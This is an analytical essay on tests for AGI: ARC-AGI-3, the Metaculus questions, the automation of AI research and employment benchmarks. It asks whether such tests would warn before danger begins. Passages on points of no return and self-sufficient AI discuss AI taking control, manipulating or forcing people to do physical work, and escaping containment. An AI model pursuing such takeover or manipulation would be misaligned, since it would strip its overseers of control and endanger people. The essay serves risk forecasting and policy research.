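A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model what is happening, carries out the actions the model chooses, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In a long game, a model that loses track of what it has tried may repeat its mistakes. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for models from every company. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

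OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize also published the 99.9% score, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The two statements only partly conflict, because OpenAI's was about the test and a system can saturate a test without being general.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with another company's model. The higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do in practice, provided that the memory features are also available for other kinds of work. If OpenAI had designed them for these games, ARC Prize's warning about the cleverness of developers would apply. A government looking for early warnings should probably pay attention to the higher score in either case, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would choose the better harness.

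Astra is obviously not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but its scores show that a test's difficulty is a poor guide to what passing it will mean. ARC-AGI-3 was about as difficult for AI as a test can be when it came out, yet ARC Prize didn't think a near-perfect score six months later settled whether a system was general.

### Metaculus's two questions

A list of different tasks might avoid some of these problems. Metaculus uses such lists to define both "weakly general AI" and the more demanding "first general AI system". The four tasks for weakly general AI are a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus described all four as easy for a typical college-educated person.

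The other question requires only that at least some people can do each task. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives the four criteria:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine;
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, using suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people;
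- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on the first attempt.

A newer version of the question, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026, drops the 75% minimum and keeps the 90% average. A score below 75% in one subject would therefore no longer disqualify a system whose average still reached 90%.

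The latest median forecast on Metaculus is 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Forecasters are very uncertain about both, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. The weak forecast has also changed a good deal. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an earlier median of January 2026, a date that has now passed. In June 2026, the median was still June 2028.

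Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which has also passed. One of those dates could still turn out to be right, because Metaculus backdates the event.

### Why the weak question is still open

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that AI had completed three of the weak question's four parts by February 2026. On this account, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT, and GPT-4.5 a test equivalent to the Loebner Silver Prize, which left only the Atari game.

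That count is generous. Metaculus requires 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, and OpenAI reported a score below 80% for GPT-3 on WinoGrande. GPT-4.5 did well with ordinary participants who had five minutes, which may not satisfy someone who expects judges as persistent as those in a serious contest. Mollick also credits the three passes to three different models, but the Metaculus question requires one system to do everything. A newer model could probably do everything GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but someone still has to demonstrate that.

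Another problem with the Turing part is that nobody can win a Loebner Silver Prize any more. The contest last took place in 2019, in a format without judges. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The weak question is still usable because it allows a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but people now have to decide which tests are similar enough.

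The early limit on how many SAT exams could be in the training data was also a problem. AI companies train models on much of the public web, where old exams are easy to find, and outsiders usually can't check what data a company used.

A company could probably settle the matter, perhaps without a public demonstration, because the rules accept a credible statement from the developers that their system meets all of the criteria. But it has little to gain from training its best model to explore a 1984 Atari game. One participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible* suggested that if a company can already build such a system, most of the uncertainty is about when it will be worth the trouble. The forecast may therefore reflect companies' interests as much as their systems' abilities.

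### Whether four narrow tasks add up to a general one

In an online debate about these forecasts, one critic argued that both Metaculus questions are just lists of indicators, none of which implies generality. Apart from the Turing test, the weak question's tasks are narrow, and a system could do them without being good at anything else. A developer could train a model on games very similar to *Montezuma's Revenge* and then use the permitted 100 hours on the real game. The critic expected that a company might build a system to do well on the list just for the publicity.

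The defender replied that the list works because one unified system has to do everything on it. A system that can do four such different tasks can presumably do many others.

Suppose a test has four tasks, and a general system has a 95% chance of passing each one while a narrow system has a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio for passing one task is then 95/50, or 1.9. If the tasks are independent, a general system passes all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a narrow one about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the ratio rises to about 13. But if the tasks are fully correlated, so that any system that passes one passes them all, the last three add no evidence and the ratio is still 1.9.

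Reality is probably somewhere between these cases. Suppose developers have trained one in five narrow systems for all four tasks, and these systems always pass. The rest pass less often, so that half of all narrow systems still pass any given task. About 22% of narrow systems would then pass all four.

| | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing system is general, starting from 10% |
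|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Four independent tasks | 81% | 6% | 13 | 59% |
| Four tasks, one in five narrow systems trained for the list | 81% | 22% | 3.8 | 30% |
| Four fully correlated tasks | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |

Four tasks can be much better evidence than one, but only if they are close to independent. Winograd schemas, SAT questions and text conversations all depend heavily on language, so a model trained on enough text may improve at all three together. If those three were fully correlated and only the Atari game were independent, the four tasks would provide as much evidence as two independent ones, with a ratio of about 3.6.

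The rule about unified systems does less to prevent this than it seems to. As the critic pointed out, a single neural network is unified even if its developers trained it for each task on the list. They could take an existing model such as GPT-5 and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The same network would then do all of them and could talk about what it was doing, as the rules require. Metaculus says this requirement is not meant to test introspection, so the explanations might not have to be accurate.

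But the critic's example starts with GPT-5, which could already do a great many things and so would need little extra training. Getting a chess program to pass would be much harder. The example shows that a pass might add little to what we already knew about GPT-5, but it doesn't show that a really narrow system could pass. The defender also observed that nobody seems to have tried the extra training, even though it looks possible.

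Test designers could make a list harder to train for by keeping some of the tasks secret until the test, or by replacing them each time. More detailed results would also help. Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News that many developers publish only one accuracy figure for each benchmark. If they published a model's answers to individual questions, outsiders could check whether it had learned something broad or had just become good at certain kinds of question.

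### Tests that most people would fail

Making the list longer or harder would exclude more of the narrow systems, but also more of the general ones. With ten independent tasks at the same pass rates, passing all ten would be overwhelming evidence that a system is general, with a likelihood ratio over 600. But a general system would fail at least one of the ten tasks 40% of the time.

Including a badly chosen task is worse than leaving it out. Suppose three of the four tasks are as before, but the fourth is something like a video game that rewards specialised training, which general systems pass only 30% of the time and narrow ones still pass half the time. The first three tasks alone have a ratio of about 6.9, and adding the fourth weakens the evidence by reducing the ratio to 4.1. It also delays the warning, because about three-quarters of general systems would now fail the test as a whole.

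Metaculus's stronger question has some of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90% of the exam questions in their own fields right, and that people without specialist knowledge got about 35%. A score of 90% across all 57 subjects is roughly what a panel of experts would get. Almost no individual could do it, though several language models already have. The racing car has the opposite problem, because a person who can't use their hands would fail to build it, however intelligent they were, and so would an AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot.

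One response is to test how well a system learns instead of how much it already knows. The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks of AGI as the ability to figure out things one doesn't yet know how to do. A test could therefore compare an AI with an ordinary person given a month of training for each task. This would be fairer to people and harder for a program that has only the skill its makers built in, but it would be slow and expensive to run for more than a few tasks.

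ARC-AGI-3 is a much cheaper test of learning and doesn't require genius, but it covers only one kind of learning, in small artificial worlds where mistakes have no consequences and results arrive within minutes. A job may take months to learn, from colleagues who disagree and customers who don't say what they want. The only convincing test of that kind of learning may be to let the system do the job.

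## Tests that may be passed only after the danger has begun

Letting an AI system do a real job for months would give convincing evidence of general ability, but for some jobs it would also be risky. If the job were AI research, a system that passed would already be speeding up the development of its successors. A demanding test can also come too late because the skill it requires comes with other, more dangerous skills, or because it measures economic changes that lag years behind the technology. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

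### Automating AI research

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine much cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many AI researchers now take some version of this argument seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

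One demanding test is whether an AI system can do everything a company's research staff does. Few people would dismiss a passing result. But the company could put thousands of copies of the system to work the same day, so if the ability itself is dangerous, the test gives no advance warning.

Whether the hazard begins that day depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback has to be. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. In their baseline model, progress keeps accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power if:

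a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- a is how much faster new improvements come when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. It can be low because the easy ideas go first.
- b is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are 1% more efficient.
- c is how much faster new improvements come when AI is 1% more capable.

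The total has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up by itself, because the growth rate is the flow of improvements divided by the efficiency already reached. If efficiency rises by 1% and the flow rises by less than that, the growth rate falls. In an invented example where a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 1, the total is 0.9, so progress slows down unless people add more resources. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up even without more resources.

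Automating AI research could therefore lead to Good's explosion, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. The research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost only halves, however clever the AI is, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

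They also roughly estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, measuring AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They find that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase has been about 9% per point. At 9%, productivity doubles after about eight points, and at 15% it doubles after about five. The feedback is therefore not strong enough yet, but it has been getting stronger, and a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future is still possible under their model. The 9% comes partly from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong.

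The loop could become strong enough to meet the condition while people were still doing some of the research, perhaps because they were better at choosing which ideas to try. In that case, AI would pass a test of complete automation only after the acceleration had begun.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, without improving much at work where success is harder to verify. A test of general intelligence could then miss the acceleration. But a narrow acceleration might also be less dangerous, since the system doing the research would not necessarily be good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think the progress might eventually spread to other kinds of work, and the warning time would depend on how long that took.

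Forecasters disagree about how likely a large speed-up is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

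By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 8% to 18% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so the superforecasters apparently thought that an AI that beat human researchers at month-long projects would be only modest evidence of a threefold speed-up, even though such an AI would be extraordinary by today's standards.

### How much AI research is already automated

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, this means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

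An intern by this definition is well short of full automation, because people still decide what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's published figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

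Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders should treat the 26% cautiously.

Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress. This is compatible with the 26%. Even if Claude did its share of the work instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and if the tasks have to be done one after another, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The share of work that AI leads could therefore grow a great deal before the overall pace doubled.

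Self-reporting can be biased in either direction. A company raising money may want its AI to seem close to automating research, while one worried about regulation may prefer to stress how much people still do. OpenAI published its announcement the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of faster progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

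Outsiders would probably learn of a rapid acceleration late. A company can use a model for research months before releasing it, and some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried about progress speeding up out of public view. If independent testers see only released models, any test of research ability will also give months less warning. Regular reports from inside the companies would help, especially if someone else could check them.

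### Being able to do science

Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, prefers the term "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as a person can. As an alternative, he suggests defining it as AI that matches smart people across all the scientific work they do in one hard science. Such an AI would have to design experiments, operate equipment, and come up with new ideas that turn out to be true and important. It would have to be about as productive as a scientist who makes varied, original contributions, though not necessarily one who could win a Nobel Prize. Bensinger didn't think GPT-4 came close to reasoning about the physical world in this way.

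This is a demanding test, and a pass would worry people mainly because of what else the AI could do. AI research is a technical field, so an AI that could do original physics or chemistry could probably contribute to it too. The same skills would help someone design weapons. (See "Whether dangerous abilities arrive together with general ability" for how closely biological and cyber abilities are connected to general ability.) Bensinger expects such a system to far surpass human scientists quickly or even immediately. If he is right, the period in which AI is about as good as a human scientist might be too short for anyone to run the test, agree on the result and act on it.

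One critic complained that "STEM-level" names a subject, not a level, since it could mean high-school science, a PhD, or the work of all humanity at a hundred times the speed. Bensinger's comparison with a productive scientist mostly answers this objection, but judges would still have to decide which scientist and how original the contributions must be.

Judges would also have to wait for the results. To find out whether a new idea in materials science is true, someone has to make the material and measure it, and other scientists may need a year to decide whether the idea was important. Meanwhile, the system would already have the ability, and its developers might have built a better system. Judges could save time by using questions whose answers other scientists had found but not published. However, this would not test whether the system can choose questions worth asking, which is a large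 part of original research.

A more serious problem is that a dangerous system might never pass. An AI that is brilliant at chemistry but can't operate laboratory equipment would fail Bensinger's test, yet a person with a laboratory could follow its instructions and do a great deal of harm. A test that requires every part of a scientist's job will be passed too late, if at all, when the danger requires only some of those parts and people can supply the rest.

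### Waiting for effects on jobs and the economy

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Job performance is closer to what most people want to know about AI than conversation is. The test is also hard to pass by a trick, because employers usually notice when they are paying for useless work.

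Nilsson was interested in whether machines are able to do the jobs. The most convincing evidence would be machines actually doing them, but employers may take a long time to adopt even a very capable system, because they have to learn what it can do, change how they work, and sometimes wait for regulators.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long this delay might be. He defines AGI as AI that is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates how long after AGI various other things will happen:

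| Event | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years |
| AI does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years |

Alexander therefore expects AI will probably surpass human geniuses before it does half of knowledge-work jobs. Anyone who used doing half of those jobs as the test for AGI would recognise AGI about ten years late, on his median estimate. He bases this partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. But AI has spread faster so far, and a sufficiently capable AI could help companies adopt it.

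Some dangers may depend on AI being widely used. Alexander thinks AI probably could not become unstoppable unless it were either widely used or far more intelligent than people. If wide use is necessary, the delays that make an employment test late would also delay the danger, so the test would be more useful than it seems. But Alexander's median estimates put both the passing of the test and the danger ten years after AGI, which leaves no time to respond. Slow adoption offers no protection against a danger that requires only one copy of a system, such as help with a biological weapon.

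Economic growth would be an even later signal. It depends on how much people use AI, how much they invest, and which parts of the economy AI can't improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave only a one in ten chance that advanced economies would grow by 10% or more in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. Someone waiting for growth that fast would probably not see it even in a world full of very capable AI. GDP also leaves out much of the value of free things such as Wikipedia.

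If an AI took control and used the world's resources for its own purposes, GDP might even fall. One proposed alternative is the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. This would detect a huge expansion of industry whether or not people benefited from it. But people or AIs would first have to build the power stations, and by then it might be too late to intervene.

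Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, proposes a more vivid and more demanding milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". If every human suddenly died, these AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair power stations, mine the materials for new chips and make them, and eventually invent technology beyond anything people have now.

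Whether a self-sufficient population of AI systems exists depends partly on deployment. AI systems might be capable of running every chip factory while people still did all the repairs. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can, probably within a couple of years, and people who expect more resistance really disagree with her about the future. In early 2026, she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

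Nobody can run this test directly, because it would require removing all the people. Judges would have to infer the result from smaller demonstrations, such as robots that maintain a power station for a year without help. Cotra expects a period when people still do occasional tasks and it's unclear whether the AI systems could manage without them.

The milestone matters for safety because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But it could take control much earlier and manipulate or force people to do the physical work. So although the milestone is useful to forecast, Cotra warns against waiting for a self-sufficient population before putting safeguards in place.

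### The point of no return

If demanding milestones come too late, the natural alternative is to ask when it becomes too late to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), calls this the point of no return. He argues that it could come years before AI controls the world, and before other popular milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years. He gives three examples:

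- A company has built a superhuman AI but still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rival companies will soon build and release their own. There isn't enough time to persuade them not to.
- Many weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than people learn to make them safe, and they earn so much money that politicians can't slow them down.
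- AI has become very good at persuasion but not at much else. Its effects on public debate have left people too divided to take the risks seriously.

Only the first example involves a system that would pass a demanding test of general intelligence. In the other two, no system is general when people lose the chance to act, so a more accurate test wouldn't help. These examples show how a high-bar test could fail, but not how likely that is. The third seems the least convincing, because people have often settled on policies despite bitter disagreement.

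Kokotajlo acknowledges that people may lose influence gradually, over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. One critic argued that a point of no return is not really a fact about the world. We can't say when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball without knowing how strong our net is. Similarly, AI might be past the point of no return for one group and not for another. Kokotajlo replied that he meant the point at which a particular group loses most of its remaining influence.

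That reply seems adequate, but it means that there are many points of no return, each depending on what people intend to do. A government might need three years to set up an inspection agency and three days to order a company to turn off a computer. If the response must be in place within two years, the government has already missed the deadline for starting the agency but can still give the order. A test that gives one year's warning would come too late for the agency but in time for the order. The date also depends on who is responding, since a small charity can't give such an order.

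Alexander's definition in Astral Codex Ten, which depends less on anyone's plans, is the point at which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. That point could come because the AI could eliminate humanity immediately, or because AI controlled so much of the economy and government that people could no longer change course. This definition is easier to connect to what an AI can do, but it leaves out cases where people could stop an AI but wouldn't agree to do so.

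### Ability is not the same as harm

The main objection is that an AI can be able to cause serious harm without ever doing so. It also needs a reason to act, which could be its own goal or a user's instruction. It needs access to computers, money, equipment or people, and it has to get past any safeguards. An AI with superhuman scientific ability might be safe if it had no wish to hurt anyone and no way to contact the outside world. On this view, a demanding test isn't too late just because a system that passes it has dangerous abilities.

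One forecasting group defined AGI using the stricter, adversarial version of the Turing test, and a critic pointed out that this definition can be wrong in both directions. An AI could pass without posing a grave risk, perhaps because it has no goals of its own or isn't powerful enough to overcome human resistance. It might also have little effect on the economy, if regulators restricted it or it cost more than a human worker. Another AI could transform the economy, or be able to take over the world, and still fail the test because judges recognized a quirk in its writing. The group accepted that its definition was imperfect and asked its forecasters to follow its spirit.

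The objection is right that ability alone doesn't cause harm, but this doesn't make late tests safe. Ability often takes years to develop, whereas the other conditions for harm can change quickly. A company can give a model access to the internet in an afternoon, a thief who copies the model can remove its safeguards, and a user can supply a harmful goal in one sentence. If people wait until all the conditions are in place, they may have no time left to respond. The danger threshold therefore assumes no new safeguards, so that the warning comes early enough for people to add them.

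Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AI systems to cross his point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, given how much AI companies are now doing about safety. So he thinks people would probably survive even if every test came too late. But he thinks the chance would be 50% if companies did only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. These are one blogger's guesses, but by his numbers, safety work done before the danger threshold more than halves the risk. That is a strong reason to want a warning, even if the danger might never materialise.

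The objection is stronger when the response is drastic. It would be hard to justify halting all AI research because a well-contained system could in theory do harm, but much easier to justify checking how well the system is contained. A government could match its response to the conditions that are still missing, and tighten access or security before trying to stop anyone from building more capable systems.

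### How the choice of test changes forecasts

Expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on how the survey defines it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Most forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Others forecast when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

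The gap of 77 years is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the "every task" date should not be the earlier one. One likely explanation is the order of the questions. People who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name an occupation that would be among the last automated. The other group answered the general question without first considering particular jobs. Thinking about particular jobs may make it easier to imagine what could go wrong.

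AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives simple medians of 40 years until machines can do every task and 90 years until they can do every occupation. When the survey instead asked for the chance of each within 20 years, the medians were 10% and 0.01%, a thousandfold difference. The median for automating the job of an AI researcher, the respondents' own job, was 50 years, ten years later than the median for every task.

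Question order may not fully explain the gap. It appeared again in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of occupations as including physical work, or have forecast when employers would adopt AI even though the question was about feasibility. The form of the question also affected the answers. People who gave a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

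A 2018 survey avoided some of these problems by varying only the amount of work AI could do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median dates for a 50% chance were 25 and 50 years away. If these forecasts were right and the danger began at 90%, AI would pass a government's 99% test 25 years after the danger began.

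*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the newest figures here, from a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system existed.

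| Survey | What AI has to be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 survey | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 survey | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
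| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | Nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because its dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Including the other 20% would move the experts' median date from 2050 to roughly 2057, if we interpolate between 2050 and the 75% date of 2065.

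In some ways the institute's test is easier than "every task", since it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than people. Yet the experts' date is slightly later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047. The two surveys asked different people, and the experts' forecast covers both the time needed to build AGI and any time a majority of the panel may take to agree that it has arrived.

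The experts may also be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that AI's 80% time horizon on software tasks would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

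## Whether dangerous abilities arrive together with general ability

A date for AGI is a useful warning only if dangerous abilities arrive at about the same time. The lead-time formula rests on a similar assumption, because it puts the test and the danger on one scale. But a system could become dangerous in one field while still worse than most people in many others, or it could be general and fairly harmless.

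### Two ways to measure generality

Google DeepMind's scale for general systems, with its "competent" and "expert" levels, is part of a grid called "Levels of AGI", which researchers there first proposed in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate how well a system performs separately from how broad it is:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
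|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

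A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, the best chatbots were already competent at short essays and simple programming, but they were only "emerging" overall because they did worse at most other tasks. A "competent" AGI could be superhuman at a few tasks, and its level wouldn't show whether those tasks were translation and chess or hacking and chemistry.

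Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains its skills could matter for safety. For example, a system that became strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at ethical reasoning might be dangerous. They don't expect every risk to grow with a system's capability level. An expert system would make fewer mistakes than a competent one but put more people out of work. Below the expert level, they expect most of the risk to come from how people use AI, and they place most of the extreme risks at the top two levels. They rate autonomy on a separate scale because people can give a very capable system little freedom to act.

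The grid doesn't specify which tasks count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill that gap. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and base their ten on the rest.

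Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total, and a system earns part of that for each narrower skill it has:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a paragraph | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve an unfamiliar logic puzzle | 0% | 7% |
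| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember a story from yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Write down what someone says | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
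| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Some of the weights they chose look odd for predicting danger. Planning is worth only 1% of the total, as part of on-the-spot reasoning, though a system that couldn't plan would struggle to carry out any complicated attack. Mathematics counts for at most 10%, so a system that went from good student to the best mathematician in the world might not score any higher.

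The scores also depend on judgment. The definition specifies kinds of task, but people must choose the best available tests and grade the results, so two graders could give the same model different totals. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

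In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. But they think long-term memory storage will require a breakthrough, because current models don't keep learning after training. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

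### Why one threshold doesn't fit an uneven profile

Researchers describe GPT-5's abilities as uneven because it gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a difference that an average score hides. Suppose an attack requires a score of at least 90% on three of the ten abilities and has no minimum for the others. System X scores 100% on those three and 30% on the other seven, for an average of 51%. System Y scores 80% on everything. A government that set its warning threshold at an average of 70% would be warned about Y, which can't carry out the attack, but not about X, which can. Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch X, but it would also catch a system that scored 55% on everything and couldn't carry out the attack.

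Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to simple averages for a different reason, which is that they let a system make up for a complete lack of one ability by being very good at another. Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

Generalised mean = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise imbalance more. For two scores of 100% and 25%, the result is 62.5% when p is 1, 50% as p approaches 0, and 40% when p is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's slightly different figure for GPT-5's ordinary average.

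Those figures depend heavily on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for scores of zero. Without the substitution, a single zero would make the result zero whenever p was 0 or less. With GPT-5's published scores and p at 0, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives about 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives about 39%.

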